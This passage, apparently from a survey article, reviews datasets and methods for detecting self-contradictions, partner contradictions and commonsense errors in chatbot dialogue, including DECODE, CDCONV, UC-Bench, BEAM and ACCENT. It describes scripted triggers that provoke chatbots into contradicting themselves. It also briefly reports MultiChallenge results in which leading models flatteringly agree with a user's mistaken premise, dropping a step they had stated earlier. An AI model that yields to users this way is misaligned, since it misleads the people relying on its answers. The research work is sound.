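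The scores are more useful for comparing bots. Nie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the detector's average probability for each bot and the share of that bot's messages that people had marked as contradictions. A detector that raises too many false alarms can still rank bots sensibly if it raises them at a similar rate for each one.

The utterance-based detector also flagged bot messages more often when more annotators considered them contradictory. It flagged 74.3% of those that all three annotators considered contradictions, 44.3% of those that only one did, and 5.5% of messages by people. The unstructured detector's rates for the same groups were closer together, at 50.1%, 31.7% and 14.0%.

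High scores on human-written contradictions are a poor guide to which model will do better on human–bot conversations, even among models with the same design. Among the utterance-based models, BART beat RoBERTa by 1.3 points on the human-written test but did 5.5 points worse on the human–bot test.

*CDCONV* criticises DECODE for relying mostly on human-written contradictions, and the deleted-evidence test supports that criticism. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) instead trains detectors on contradictions that chatbots produced.

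### What pairing loses

The utterance-based design avoids mixing up the speakers by discarding everything the user says, including the questions the bot is answering. In another example from *CDCONV*, a user asks whether the bot likes noodles, and it answers that it loves rice. The user then asks, "Don't you like noodles?" and the bot says, "I dislike!" Without the questions, the two answers look like a change of mind about rice, when in fact the bot likes rice and dislikes noodles.

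Missing context can also hide contradictions. *VISTA* did much better when its models could read the full dialogue as well as the separate claims, mostly because they found contradictions they had missed.

A detector that doesn't take the user's messages as input can also flag a requested change as a contradiction. Shil and Samui give the example of a user who asks for a new advertising slogan to replace an earlier one. A detector that compares the bot's two slogans flags a conflict, although the bot did what the user asked.

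Some contradictions occur within a single message. When asked whether it had children, one chatbot in *CDCONV* replied, "No, I only have a daughter." The utterance-based detector never compares a message with itself, so it can catch this only by luck. *CDCONV* inspected 200 conversations with two Chinese chatbots and found that 16% of the contradictions were of this kind.

Some contradictions involve three or more messages. Suppose a bot says that it only eats out on Fridays, that it went to a restaurant yesterday, and that today is Wednesday. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't. Even a perfect pairwise model would miss this contradiction, because it would give every pair a low score and the maximum of those scores would also be low. Welleck and colleagues deliberately left out relationships that need more than two sentences.

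*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that the problem can be arbitrarily large. Its proof amounts to assigning *N* people, where *N* is at least three, to *N* − 1 rooms. For each pair of people, there is a statement that the two sleep in different rooms, which makes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 statements. Any two of these statements are compatible, but they can't all be true because at least two people have to share a room.

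With four people and three rooms, there are six statements. Dropping any one of them removes the contradiction, because the two people it mentioned can now share a room. A detector that compared five statements at a time would therefore find nothing wrong. Casual chat is unlikely to contain many puzzles like this, but it is easy to imagine contradictions like the restaurant one in a long conversation. An alternative is to judge a whole set of statements at once, which is the task in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025).

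### Restoring the missing words

Jin and colleagues kept the pairwise design, but their system first rewrites each of the bot's messages so that a reader can understand it alone. In one of their examples, a bot calls itself a huge fan of Star Wars. When the user mentions never having seen a Star Wars film, the bot answers, "Neither have I." The system rewrites this as "I have never seen a Star Wars movie", which a pairwise detector can compare with the bot's earlier claim.

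To train the rewriter, annotators restored whatever was missing from four messages in each of 10,000 short dialogues, making 40,000 training examples. Two annotators worked on each message independently, and a third chose or corrected the final version. When people checked the best model's rewrites of bot messages, they judged 98.0% correct and 93.1% complete enough to understand without context.

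This didn't improve contradiction detection much. Jin and colleagues relabelled the human–bot dialogues to remove the problem with single messages, then tested the utterance-based detector on them with and without rewriting. On the larger of their two test sets, rewriting raised F1+ from 71.9% to 73.2%.

Using three rewriters and averaging their scores raised F1+ further, to 75.7%. Most of this gain came from precision, which rose from 73.2% to 80.1%, while recall rose only from 70.6% to 71.7%. This is a little surprising, since one might expect a method meant to reveal hidden contradictions to mainly improve recall. Averaging several models often helps by itself, and Jin and colleagues don't report an average of three detectors without rewriting, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from rewriting.

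A simpler fix, attaching the user's previous message to each bot message, supplies much of the same missing information but lowered F1+ from 71.9% to 66.6%. The detector apparently couldn't pick out the relevant words from the longer text. Bad rewrites from a rewriter trained on an existing dataset of questions lowered F1+ even more, to 46.3%.

Even perfect rewriting would solve only part of the problem. Jin and colleagues examined 95 contradictions that the original detector had missed and found that the bot's last message was incomplete in 28 of them. Rewriting those messages by hand let the detector catch 18, less than a fifth of the 95. Rewriting them automatically let it catch 15, which is close to the best this approach can do.

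The 13 that remained after automatic rewriting often required some reasoning. One bot said it had two daughters, then gave their ages as 4, 5 and 8. The main difficulty is that the detector has to count the ages, but the rewriter also made the dialogue more confusing by changing "They're a handful!" to "Your daughters are a handful!", which made them the user's daughters. Shil and Samui also list changed numbers and differently worded opposites among the things that pairwise NLI models often get wrong.

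Another bot said it had never been to the United States. When the user asked where it lived, it said it lived on "the south side of the state". Recognising the contradiction requires knowing that "the state" probably means an American one. A third called itself a college student and later mentioned an apartment near its job. Jin and colleagues count this as a failure of logical reasoning by the detector, but many students have jobs, so the detector may have been right.

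## Collecting examples of self-contradiction

Most of DECODE's contradictions come from people who contradicted themselves on purpose. Chatbots do it by accident, for example by losing track of who said what, and their mistakes can look quite different. But when Chujie Zheng and colleagues read 200 conversations with the Chinese chatbots EVA and PLATO for *CDCONV*, they found only about one contradiction every 30 turns. Collecting thousands of natural examples would take a long time, so researchers who want that many have to provoke them.

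### Provoking a chatbot

Zheng and colleagues noticed that the bots were more likely to contradict themselves when the user wrote something short and uninformative, asked about an earlier part of the conversation, or asked for similar information twice. They wrote programs to imitate these habits.

Each *CDCONV* conversation has four messages. A crowd worker writes the first, the bot replies, a program supplies the user's second message, and the bot replies again. Annotators judge the bot's second reply. This table shows how often that reply was contradictory. Each figure is the sum of the rounded rates for the dataset's three categories of contradiction.

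| The user's second message | EVA | PLATO |
|---|---|---|
| Something short, such as "Emm" | 18% | 31% |
| A question about something the bot said | 42% | 30% |
| A question about something the user said | 40% | 35% |
| The same kind of question, starting "Do you know" | 68% | 49% |
| The user's first question, translated into English and back | 32% | 30% |
| The first question with a synonym swapped in | 33% | 25% |
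| The first question with an antonym swapped in | 41% | 22% |
| The first question with a negative added | 39% | 23% |

The trigger "Do you know" worked best on both bots. In one example, the user says that chrysanthemums bloom beautifully in autumn, and the bot agrees that they are beautiful and calls autumn its lucky season. The user then asks, "Do you know which season chrysanthemum blooms in?" and the bot says it doesn't. The bot has mainly failed to recall what the user said, so this is closer to a partner contradiction than a self-contradiction. About a quarter of the contradictory conversations in *CDCONV* came from this trigger, so the dataset is a less pure test of self-contradiction than DECODE.

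Annotators found that 39% of the programs' questions with an antonym were not fluent Chinese, and they discarded those conversations, along with any in which the bot ignored the question. Two annotators labelled each conversation, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. Of about 17,000 conversations, they kept 11,660, including 4,351 with contradictions.

### Three kinds of contradiction

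*CDCONV* sorts its contradictions by what the reply conflicts with:

- **Within one sentence** (12% of the contradictions): the reply conflicts with itself.
- **Role confusion** (18%): the reply would make more sense coming from the user.
- **Against the history** (70%): the reply conflicts with an earlier message.

In an example of role confusion, a bot says it is in the third year of junior high school and asks, "and you?" The user answers only "Emm", and the bot then says that it is older and in the third year of senior high, answering its own question as if it were the user. The reply also contradicts the bot's earlier statement about its school year, but annotators gave each reply only one label. They checked the categories in the order above and stopped at the first that fitted.

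PLATO confused the roles in 27% of its replies to short messages, compared with 14% for EVA, while EVA more often contradicted itself within a sentence. The overall mix of contradictions is fairly close to that in the 200 natural conversations, where Zheng and colleagues found that the three categories made up 16%, 18% and 54% of contradictions. Most of the rest concerned facts or the current time, which *CDCONV* leaves out. The triggers therefore seem to have made contradictions more common without greatly changing the mix.

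### Which kind is hardest to detect

Zheng and colleagues trained three Chinese language models to assign each reply to one of the three categories or to "no contradiction". They compared three designs. The first uses only the bot's two messages, like the pairwise detectors for DECODE, and the second uses the whole conversation. The third runs three classifiers in sequence, each of which detects one category using only the messages relevant to it. These are the F1 scores for RoBERTa, which had the best overall accuracy.

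| Category | Bot's two messages | Whole conversation | Three classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one sentence | 29.1% | 28.8% | 33.0% |
| Role confusion | 46.5% | 43.3% | 48.1% |
| Against the history | 63.4% | 70.9% | 71.0% |
| No contradiction | 81.2% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

Contradictions within a sentence were clearly the hardest for the other two models as well, probably partly because the whole dataset contains only about 530 of them. Some also require background knowledge. In one conversation, a bot that has said it likes dogs is asked whether it dislikes animals, and replies, "I don't. I like dogs!" A detector has to know that dogs are animals, and the models labelled this reply either "no contradiction" or a contradiction of the history. The second answer is reasonable, since the reply conflicts with the bot's earlier message, but it counts as a mistake. The category scores therefore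 understate how often the models detected a contradiction.

When the models only had to decide whether there was a contradiction, the best RoBERTa design was right 80.4% of the time. Always answering "no contradiction" would score about 63%. Models trained only on general Chinese NLI pairs barely beat that, at 64% to 66%.

Reading the whole conversation improved accuracy by one to three percentage points over reading the bot's messages alone. Nie and colleagues found the opposite on their human–bot test. In *CDCONV*, bots wrote both the contradictory and the consistent replies, so a detector can't tell them apart by spotting a crowd worker's style. Many of the bots' answers make no sense without the question.

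However, a detector that reads the user's messages may pick up a different shortcut. In the finished dataset, 60% of replies to "Do you know" questions are contradictory, compared with 26% of replies to short messages. A detector that flagged only the "Do you know" conversations would be right about 66% of the time, three points better than never flagging anything. The published scores don't show how much of the gain from context came from this shortcut.

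### Ten thousand contradictions from eight models

Shiki Sato and colleagues wanted enough model-written contradictions to train a detector. For *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, they used eight English-language models: two versions of PLATO, four of BlenderBot, OPT-66B and ChatGPT.

They provoked contradictions with follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the other speaker has said. When they examined 50 of the bot contradictions that Nie and colleagues had collected, half were answers to such questions. To find more of these questions in existing human conversations, they gave each candidate question *q* a score:

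*P*(*q* | conversation without the messages in between) / *P*(*q* | conversation without the original remark)

Here *P* is the probability that BlenderBot assigns to the question. Suppose one speaker mentions hurting a toe doing ballet, the two discuss how much it hurts, and the other asks, "Do you do ballet practice often?" The question still makes sense without the discussion of the pain, so the top probability stays high. Without the remark about ballet, the question seems unprompted, so the bottom probability is low and the score is high. In a pilot with ten judges per reply, choosing questions this way at least doubled the share of replies that four or more judges considered contradictory.

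Sato and colleagues picked 4,350 high-scoring questions and had each model answer in place of the person. In the ballet conversation, one model replied, "I don't do ballet myself". For each answer, they generated 100 candidates and kept the one that a detector trained on DECODE scored as most likely to be a contradiction. This filtering saved annotation work, but it complicates the later comparison of detectors.

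Three crowd workers judged each reply against the original remark. A reply counted as contradictory if at least two of them flagged it, and as clean only if none did. This produced 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 clean replies. Replies that exactly one worker flagged, apparently about a fifth of the total, are in neither group. The clean examples are therefore more clear-cut than those a detector would meet in use. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.41 and 0.47.

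### How models' contradictions differ from people's

The most obvious difference is that models sometimes contradict themselves within a single message. For example, OPT-66B wrote that it had been to a place, then that the place was in a country it had never visited. Sato and colleagues checked 50 contradictory replies from each model and found such contradictions in 8% to 24% of them for every model except ChatGPT, which had none. They also found none in 200 human-written contradictions from DECODE, which is unsurprising because Nie and colleagues had asked their workers to contradict an earlier message.

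Models also contradict themselves by stating the other speaker's facts as their own. In one conversation, the first speaker has had snow and the partner has had rain all weekend. When the first speaker is asked about the weekend, PLATO-2 generates the reply that it was good "to enjoy the cold rain". A crowd worker inventing a contradiction would be more likely to deny that it had snowed.

Finally, models' contradictions are often ambiguous. In one dialogue, a speaker says they had a promising interview. When asked how it went, PLATO-2, replying as that speaker, says it went well "because they called me back to set up an interview". This is a contradiction if the reply refers to the same interview, but not if it refers to a second one. When at least one of three workers saw a contradiction, the other two agreed 78.4% of the time for human-written replies, but only 30.4% of the time for models'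 replies.

That gap probably exaggerates the difference. DECODE's writers were all trying to contradict themselves, whereas most of the models' replies contained no contradiction, so workers had far more chances to flag one by mistake. In the pilot, at least one of the ten judges flagged 28% to 39% of replies, but four or more flagged only 1% to 6%. Some of the "ambiguous" contradictions may be one person's error.

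### What transfers between datasets

Sato and colleagues then trained two pairwise RoBERTa detectors, one on part of DECODE and the other on the models' replies. Each training set had 8,023 contradictory and 8,023 clean examples. They also trained a third detector on all of DECODE, which is about twice as much data.

The training data excluded replies from whichever model was being tested. The first test used different conversations from the same source as the training data. Two others used Topical-Chat and DailyDialog, collections of human conversations from elsewhere, and included questions of any kind. The table gives accuracy, averaged over the models in the three middle rows. Guessing would score 50% throughout.

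| Test | Half of DECODE | Models' replies | All of DECODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written contradictions | 95.2% | 84.2% | 95.8% |
| Models' replies, same source | 59.4% | 74.9% | 61.3% |
| Models' replies, Topical-Chat | 61.1% | 76.0% | 64.4% |
| Models' replies, DailyDialog | 56.4% | 71.9% | 57.1% |
| Nie and colleagues' human–bot test | 74.9% | 78.7% | 82.9% |

Training a detector on some models' contradictions helps it find those of other models. The detector trained on models' replies beat the equally large DECODE detector for every model in the three middle rows, even on unfamiliar topics. It also did reasonably well on human-written contradictions. The DECODE detector was nearly perfect on those but not much better than guessing on the models' replies.

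These tests are unfair to DECODE, though. Every reply in the middle rows, including the clean ones, was chosen because a DECODE-trained detector scored it as more likely to be a contradiction than the alternatives. A similar detector is bound to flag many of the clean replies by mistake. Consistent with this, a detector trained only on general NLI pairs from SNLI and MNLI averaged 63.0% on the same-source test, ahead of both DECODE detectors, but did worse than both on the human–bot test.

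The human–bot test avoids this problem because Nie and colleagues collected it separately. On this test, training on the models' replies beat training on the same amount of DECODE by only about four points, and training on the full DECODE dataset beat both. Sato and colleagues suggest that DECODE has an advantage here because both datasets include conversations between people who have just met. The real benefit of training on models' contradictions is probably closer to those four points than to the fifteen in the middle rows, and doubling the amount of human-written data can help more.

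### Contradictions by newer models

No one appears to have published a comparable collection of human-labelled self-contradictions by models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use the existing datasets to test newer detectors, as in *VISTA*, but these datasets mostly contain mistakes by much weaker chatbots.

The main obstacle is probably that self-contradictions have become rare. Even with follow-up questions and replies chosen to look contradictory, Sato and colleagues got only 113 contradictions from ChatGPT, alongside 3,685 replies without any. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) labelled 800 answers from real 2023 chats with 25 language models. They found 251 errors, but only nine in the category closest to self-contradiction. At that rate, collecting 1,000 examples would require labelling about 89,000 answers. Longer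 chats might yield more, since these had only two exchanges each.

Several teams have instead asked models to contradict themselves. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* used ChatGPT to write about 6,100 contradictory dialogues, because people find it hard to invent many good ones without repeating themselves. Tang and colleagues get their subtle self-contradictions the same way. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (2026) uses language models to write dialogues with intentional inconsistencies about practical tasks, such as making a booking.

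Asking a model to contradict itself on purpose takes little effort, but its deliberate contradictions may differ from its accidental ones, as people's do. The examples can also be wrong. In *TWIST*, Panda (2026) had a model write messages that contradict something the recipient said earlier. The most common defect in the pilot was evidence from the wrong speaker, and Panda now rejects items with this defect automatically.

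Other researchers provoke current models into contradicting themselves, much as Zheng and colleagues did with EVA and PLATO. *MultiChallenge* (2025) includes 50 conversations that test whether a model stands by its earlier answers. In one, the model has explained that after connecting an e-reader to wifi, the user must register it. The user later says that all that's left is to choose a book, "right?", and most of the leading models tested wrongly agree, skipping the registration step. Such conversations are useful for eliciting contradictions, but 50 are too few to train a detector.

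In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents playing real or invented people 50 questions each, most of them based on earlier answers. They gave 63 human volunteers the same interview. Five of the eight groups of agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. In four of those five, 2% to 3% of answers contradicted something said earlier, compared with 6% for the volunteers. This may be partly because the agents said less. They gave substantive answers to between 38% and 71% of questions, compared with 86% for the volunteers. Agents on the commercial service Character.ai contradicted themselves in 25% of their answers.

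A language model made all of these judgements, so the transcripts can't replace a human-labelled dataset. They do contain contradictions that only appear when three or more messages are read together, a type that *CDCONV* leaves out. For example, one agent gave its spouse's name as written on their marriage certificate, said this person had died in 2004, and later dated the marriage to 2018.

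## Detecting errors about what the partner said

In 2023, Finch, Paek and Choi looked for existing detectors to compare with ChatGPT-3.5. They found suitable ones for six of their nine labels, but none for partner contradiction. Earlier researchers had mostly studied bots that contradict themselves or their assigned personas.

### Why same-speaker detectors don't transfer

Giving a DECODE detector the user's earlier messages instead of the bot's would change only the set *S* in the formula for the utterance-based design. But the model *f* learned from pairs of messages by one speaker, in which "I" always means the same person, so it may misread pairs from two speakers.

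Suppose a user says, "I love pop," and the bot answers, "I hate pop." This is a disagreement about music, which the definition of partner contradiction excludes, but the same messages from one speaker would be a contradiction. The model receives only the two texts, so it has to give them the same score in both cases. A good self-contradiction detector would give them a high score and therefore flag the disagreement.

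Replacing the pronouns solves this problem, because "The user loves pop" and "The bot hates pop" are compatible. If the bot had said, "You hate pop, so I'll skip it," the replacement would give "The user hates pop", which contradicts what the user said.

The opposite problem arises when a user says, "I have no pets," and the bot later asks, "How is your dog?" A self-contradiction detector may miss this error because a question is neither true nor false, so it can't strictly contradict anything. The detector needs three steps to get two statements it can compare:

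1. Replace "I" in the user's message, which gives "The user has no pets."
2. Replace "your" in the bot's question, which gives "How is the user's dog?"
3. Extract the question's presupposition, meaning what it takes for granted. Whether the answer is "fine" or "ill", the user must have a dog, so the presupposition is "The user has a dog."

The statements from steps 1 and 3 conflict, provided the detector classifies dogs as pets. This table shows the same method applied to some variations.

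| User's message | Bot's reply | What the reply states or presupposes | Partner contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love pop." | "I hate pop." | The bot hates pop. | No |
| "I love pop." | "You hate pop, so I'll skip it." | The user hates pop. | Yes |
| "I have no pets." | "I have a dog." | The bot has a dog. | No |
| "I have no pets." | "How is your dog?" | The user has a dog. | Yes |
| "I have no pets." | "Do you have a dog?" | Nothing about whether the user has a dog | Yes, because the user has already answered |

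If a chatbot asks "Do you have a dog?" after the user has already answered that question, a detector that compares statements will miss the error, because the question makes no claim to compare with the user's answer. The detector needs a separate check for whether the user has already answered the question.

Speaker labels also don't show whether a bot has forgotten what the user said or is correcting a factual error. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the bot says it is Canberra, the two statements conflict no matter who made them. A detector that treats this conflict as forgetting would penalise the bot for a correct answer.

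### Chatbots that confuse themselves with their partner

The closest purpose-built detector is for bots that lose track of which speaker they are, an error that *CDCONV* calls role confusion. *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021) studied this error in LIGHT, a collection of about 8,500 conversations from a fantasy role-playing game in which each speaker plays a character with a written description. In one conversation, a bot playing a kitchen helper talks to a hunter who is selling meat, then calls itself "just a poor hunter".

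The helper's reply doesn't contradict the hunter, because both could be hunters. But most of the bot's identity mistakes seem to have been about its partner. Shuster and colleagues sorted a small sample of these mistakes by type. Their percentages are consistent with a sample of 26, in which the bot mistook its partner for its own character 15 times and misidentified the partner in some other way five times.

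To detect such mistakes, they trained a classifier to guess who said a message. It reads the setting, the earlier conversation and the message, then picks the speaker from 427 characters. During training, the message could come from any later point in the conversation, so the classifier couldn't find the answer by counting turns. The best version was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a version that read only the message.

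Another version updates its prediction of who is speaking after every word. In a conversation between a sea witch and a mermaid, its estimated probability that the sea witch was speaking rose from 55% after "Hey there" to almost 100% after "Hey there Mermaid!", since the mermaid would be unlikely to greet herself that way.

The classifier would raise many false alarms as a detector. It classified about 7% of people's messages as out of character, but annotators found a mistaken identity in 1.3% of people's messages. If those samples are comparable, at least four-fifths of its flags on people's messages were wrong. Some messages, such as greetings, could have come from either character.

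Another limitation is that the classifier checks whether a message sounds like its speaker, not whether it contradicts what the partner said. If the helper asked the hunter what he did for a living, the message would still sound like the helper, so the classifier would have no basis for flagging it.

Shuster and colleagues tried several ways to prevent mistaken identities. For each version of the bot, crowd workers held 100 conversations and marked the errors as they chatted.

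| Version | Messages with a mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bot | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Bot that can read more of the conversation | 7.4% | 38.4% |
| Classifier chooses among finished replies | 5.6% | 34.7% |
| Classifier also guides the wording of each reply | 4.3% | 33.7% |
| Training penalises all words that suggest the wrong character | 10.5% | 43.0% |
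| Training includes identifying speakers | 10.0% | 49.0% |
| Bot rereads its character description and both names as it writes | 4.8% | 28.4% |
| Bot rereads them, and classifier chooses among replies | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| People | 1.3% | 5% |

The best combination reduced mistaken identities by about 65%. With only 100 conversations per version, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

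Forgetting the start of the conversation can't fully explain why the bot confuses the speakers' identities. The standard bot reads only the last 128 tokens (words and word fragments), so it soon loses its character description, but expanding this to 1,024 tokens didn't help. Training the bot to identify who was speaking wasn't enough either. That version picked the right character about 87% of the time, but it confused the identities more often than the standard bot when it wrote its own replies.

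Crowd workers marked contradictions separately from mistaken identities. When the classifier guided the wording of replies, mistaken identities fell by about a third, but contradictions stayed at 8.3% of messages. The best combination reduced contradictions to 5.3%. Even a good detector of mistaken identities therefore seems to be a poor substitute for a general contradiction detector.

### Forgetting what a caller said

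Newer evaluations often test assistants that carry out tasks, and some of them include errors about what the user said under another name. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, test voice agents on simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare HR department and an IT help desk. One of their checks is for "information loss", which means failing to remember or act on an established fact. An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, looks for three forms of it:

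- The agent asks again for information the caller has already given.
- The agent ignores a constraint the caller stated, such as having ruled out a particular option.
- The agent fails to use information that one of its software tools returned earlier.

The first two are close to partner contradiction. The third often has nothing to do with what the caller said.

The judge's instructions allow for the difficulties of speech. An agent may repeat a question if the transcript shows that it misheard the answer, and it may read a confirmation code back to the caller. A detector built for text chat would probably flag some of these useful repetitions.

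Bogavelli and colleagues also distinguish forgetting a caller's choice from overriding it. If an agent goes against the choice, the judge should count this as information loss only if the agent clearly forgot it. Otherwise it belongs under faithfulness, a separate score. The distinction helps developers, who would fix the two problems differently, but a transcript often doesn't show which one occurred. For example, if a caller asks for a morning flight and the agent books an evening one without comment, the judge should not count this as information loss, so the check probably misses some forgetting.

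The main results use a single rating to cover information loss, unnecessary tool use, repetition and poor questions. Across 12 systems, 38.8% of calls had none of these problems, 42.4% had minor problems and 18.8% failed. Information loss therefore affected at most 61% of calls, and probably far fewer, because any of the other problems would also lower the rating.

The judge agreed with people on this rating at least as well as people agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.85 compared with 0.77). However, a judge could do well on the combined rating and still be bad at recognising information loss.

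### When the user's facts change

A user's earlier messages may be out of date. Suppose a user asks for a table for three, then says that a friend is coming and asks for a table for four. The bot should book for four, but a pairwise detector would flag that booking as well as a booking for three, because each conflicts with one of the user's requests.

Giving the detector the user's update as well doesn't help, because the utterance-based design keeps the highest score, which an extra message can raise but never lower. If booking for four conflicts with the original request, the score stays high even when the detector also sees the user's revision.

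Before labeling a reply a contradiction, a detector has to determine what the user currently wants or believes. If the user has clearly revised a request, the detector should compare the reply only with the new version. If the user has said two incompatible things without seeming to notice, the detector can't safely judge the reply against either, and the bot's best reply may be a question. For example, "How many people is the table for?" is helpful if the user has given two different party sizes, but it is a partner contradiction if the user has clearly given one.

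Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, sort users' messages along these lines:

- **Normal dialogue:** the message is compatible with everything the user still wants.
- **Explicit revision:** the user openly changes or cancels an earlier requirement, or directly states a replacement.
- **Implicit conflict:** the message conflicts with an earlier requirement that still applies, and the user gives no sign of changing it.

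Asking for a table for four is an explicit revision. In their example of an implicit conflict, a user wants to plan a trip for his wife and kids, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show, without ever saying that the children are staying at home.

Their benchmark, UC-Bench, contains 300 conversations, of which 127 end in an implicit conflict. They first tested 16 language models on 60 of these. When the models simply replied to the user, they recognised the conflict 19.8% of the time on average, and the best model 31.7%. When asked to sort messages into the three classes, the models found 25.0% of the implicit conflicts on average, and the best, Kimi K2.6, found 53.3%.

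Asking directly for a classification didn't help every model. GPT-5.5 recognised 30.0% of the conflicts when replying but only 11.7% when classifying. The models often labelled the conflicts they missed as normal dialogue.

That label may be reasonable in some cases. Parents can go to a jazz show while a babysitter looks after the children, and an assistant that questioned every such request would soon annoy users. The low scores probably reflect both a strict definition of conflict and real oversights.

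Wang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to do the sorting. To create examples of implicit conflict, they had a language model list the requirements in a real conversation, invent a new one that conflicted with them, and work it into a natural message. In a sample of 100 training examples from all three classes, one reviewer agreed with 93% of the labels and the other with 95%.

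After training on 2,487 examples, the small model reached an average F1 of 79.5% across the three classes, compared with 72.3% for Kimi K2.6, which didn't have this training. The small model had an advantage because it was trained on examples made to fit the researchers' own definitions, so the result doesn't show that it interprets users' statements better in general. But the result suggests that a small model could check for revisions and conflicts before another detector judges the bot's reply.

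### Conflicts in long histories

Two conflicting statements may be weeks apart. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAM, a set of 100 synthetic conversations between users and an assistant, each between 100,000 and 10 million tokens long. Its "knowledge update" questions test whether a model revises an old fact when given new information, and its separate "contradiction resolution" questions test whether the model can detect and reconcile inconsistent statements.

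Each conversation has two questions of each kind. An LLM judge compares each answer with a list of points it should contain and scores each point 0, 0.5 or 1.

Tavakoli and colleagues tested four models, each with three ways of accessing the conversation. In the shortest conversations, average scores for knowledge update ranged from 0.13 to 0.45, but those for contradiction resolution ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. Overall, contradiction resolution was the weakest of the ten abilities tested, and its score did not exceed 0.053 at any conversation length.

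These models, which included GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were much weaker than today's best. Still, the length of the conversations can't be the main reason they failed, since they did almost as badly on the shortest as on the longest. They may often have answered from one statement without mentioning the other.

Results from a newer model support that explanation. *SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scatters related facts across histories that average 236 sessions. Some facts complement each other, some apply at different times or in different contexts, and others contradict each other. When facts contradict each other, the assistant should recognise the conflict and deal with the uncertainty. The benchmark has 377 sets of contradictory facts, though some concern the outside world instead of the user.

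When GPT-5.4 received exactly the sessions it needed, it correctly answered 95.5% of questions about facts that applied at different times. It scored only 68.7% when the facts contradicted each other and it had to recognise that the question had no answer.

Explicit instructions helped. In a trial on one of the ten histories, Wang, Sun and colleagues compared general guidance with a prompt that told the model to look for conflicts and ask for clarification. GPT-5.4's score on contradictions rose from 63.9% to 80.6%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 8.3% to 33.3%. The percentages suggest that there were only 36 such questions, but the gains are large. Some of BEAM's near-zero scores may likewise come from models that could have mentioned a conflict but had no clear instruction to do so.

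Assistants with long histories usually can't reread everything, so they rely on memory systems that store information and retrieve what seems relevant. GPT-5.4 did worse with these systems. A-Mem, the best system for contradictions, scored 50.4% on them and 83.1% on facts that differed by time.

Part of the problem is that a memory system can lose a contradiction when it stores the conversation. Wang, Sun and colleagues measured this by taking the questions GPT-5.4 could answer from the original sessions and asking them again with the stored notes instead. With notes from the MIRIX system, it still answered 78.8% of the questions about facts that differed by time or context, but only 18.9% of those about contradictions. With A-Mem, which keeps the original conversations alongside its notes, it answered 83.8% of the questions about contradictions.

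If a user has said both that she is vegetarian and that she loves steak, but the notes about her contain only the first statement, a detector that reads the notes will classify a steakhouse suggestion as the bot's error.

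## Detecting violations of common sense

The transcript contains only one of the two conflicting statements in an error like the hatching puppies, so a detector has to supply the other.

A pairwise detector that compares each reply with a stored list of common knowledge can miss violations, because such lists mostly record what is normal. *ACCENT* (Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that writes, "I also like to paint, I just need an oxygen mask." A list may include the fact that painters need a brush, but hardly anyone would think to add that they don't need an oxygen mask. An NLI model would find no contradiction between needing a brush and needing a mask, since a painter could need both. The detector has to work out that a mask is a strange thing for a painter to need.

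### Comparing a reply with what usually happens

ACCENT automatically scores replies for event commonsense, the knowledge of how everyday events relate: what people need before doing something, what they want afterwards, and how others react. This covers much of what people mean by common sense. When annotators rated replies for common sense in general and then for event commonsense, the two ratings correlated at 0.86. The same people gave both ratings, which probably raised the correlation.

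The knowledge comes from ATOMIC 2020, a large database of everyday events and their usual causes and effects. According to one entry, a person who runs out of steam may have been exercising in the gym and is likely to feel tired. ACCENT uses COMET, a language model trained on the entries, rather than searching the database directly. COMET can also generate possible effects of events that the database doesn't contain.

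Suppose a user writes, "I had an accident," and the bot answers, "That's what I like to call the most beautiful thing." ACCENT scores the answer in four steps:

1. **Extract pairs of events.** A small language model looks for 12 kinds of relation, one at a time, within the reply and between the reply and the message before it. Here it links "PersonX has an accident" to "PersonY wants to call the most beautiful thing". The relation is what another person wants as a result.
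2. **Generate normal outcomes.** COMET receives the accident and the relation, and generates ten things that another person might want. Plausible suggestions would be to help or to call an ambulance.
3. **Measure similarity.** Another model converts each outcome into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. ACCENT compares the bot's outcome with each of COMET's ten and keeps the highest similarity.
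4. **Average.** If the reply contains several pairs of events, its score is the average of theirs.

The formula for step 3 is:

*f*(*h*, *r*, *t*) = max { cos(*e*(*t*), *e*(*tᵢ*)) : *i* = 1, …, 10 }

Here *h* is the first event, *r* the relation, *t* the outcome in the dialogue, and *t₁* to *t₁₀* are the outcomes COMET generates. The function *e* converts an outcome into a list of numbers, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. The formula uses the maximum because a reasonable reply only has to match one of the normal outcomes.

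The answer about the accident scored 0.23, and human raters gave it an average of about 1.3 out of 5. A reply in which the bot said it had just been fired for making a mistake scored 0.66, the average of three pairs of events (0.63, 0.66 and 0.68), and raters gave it 4 out of 5.

Averaging can hide a problem, though, because the sensible parts of a reply can make up for an absurd one. One bot wrote, "I want to live in a cold place before I go full on winter." People gave this only 2 out of 5, but ACCENT's average for its four pairs of events was 0.56, even though one pair scored 0.39. The DECODE detectors instead keep the most suspicious pair of messages, because one conflict is enough for a contradiction.

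### How closely the scores match human ratings

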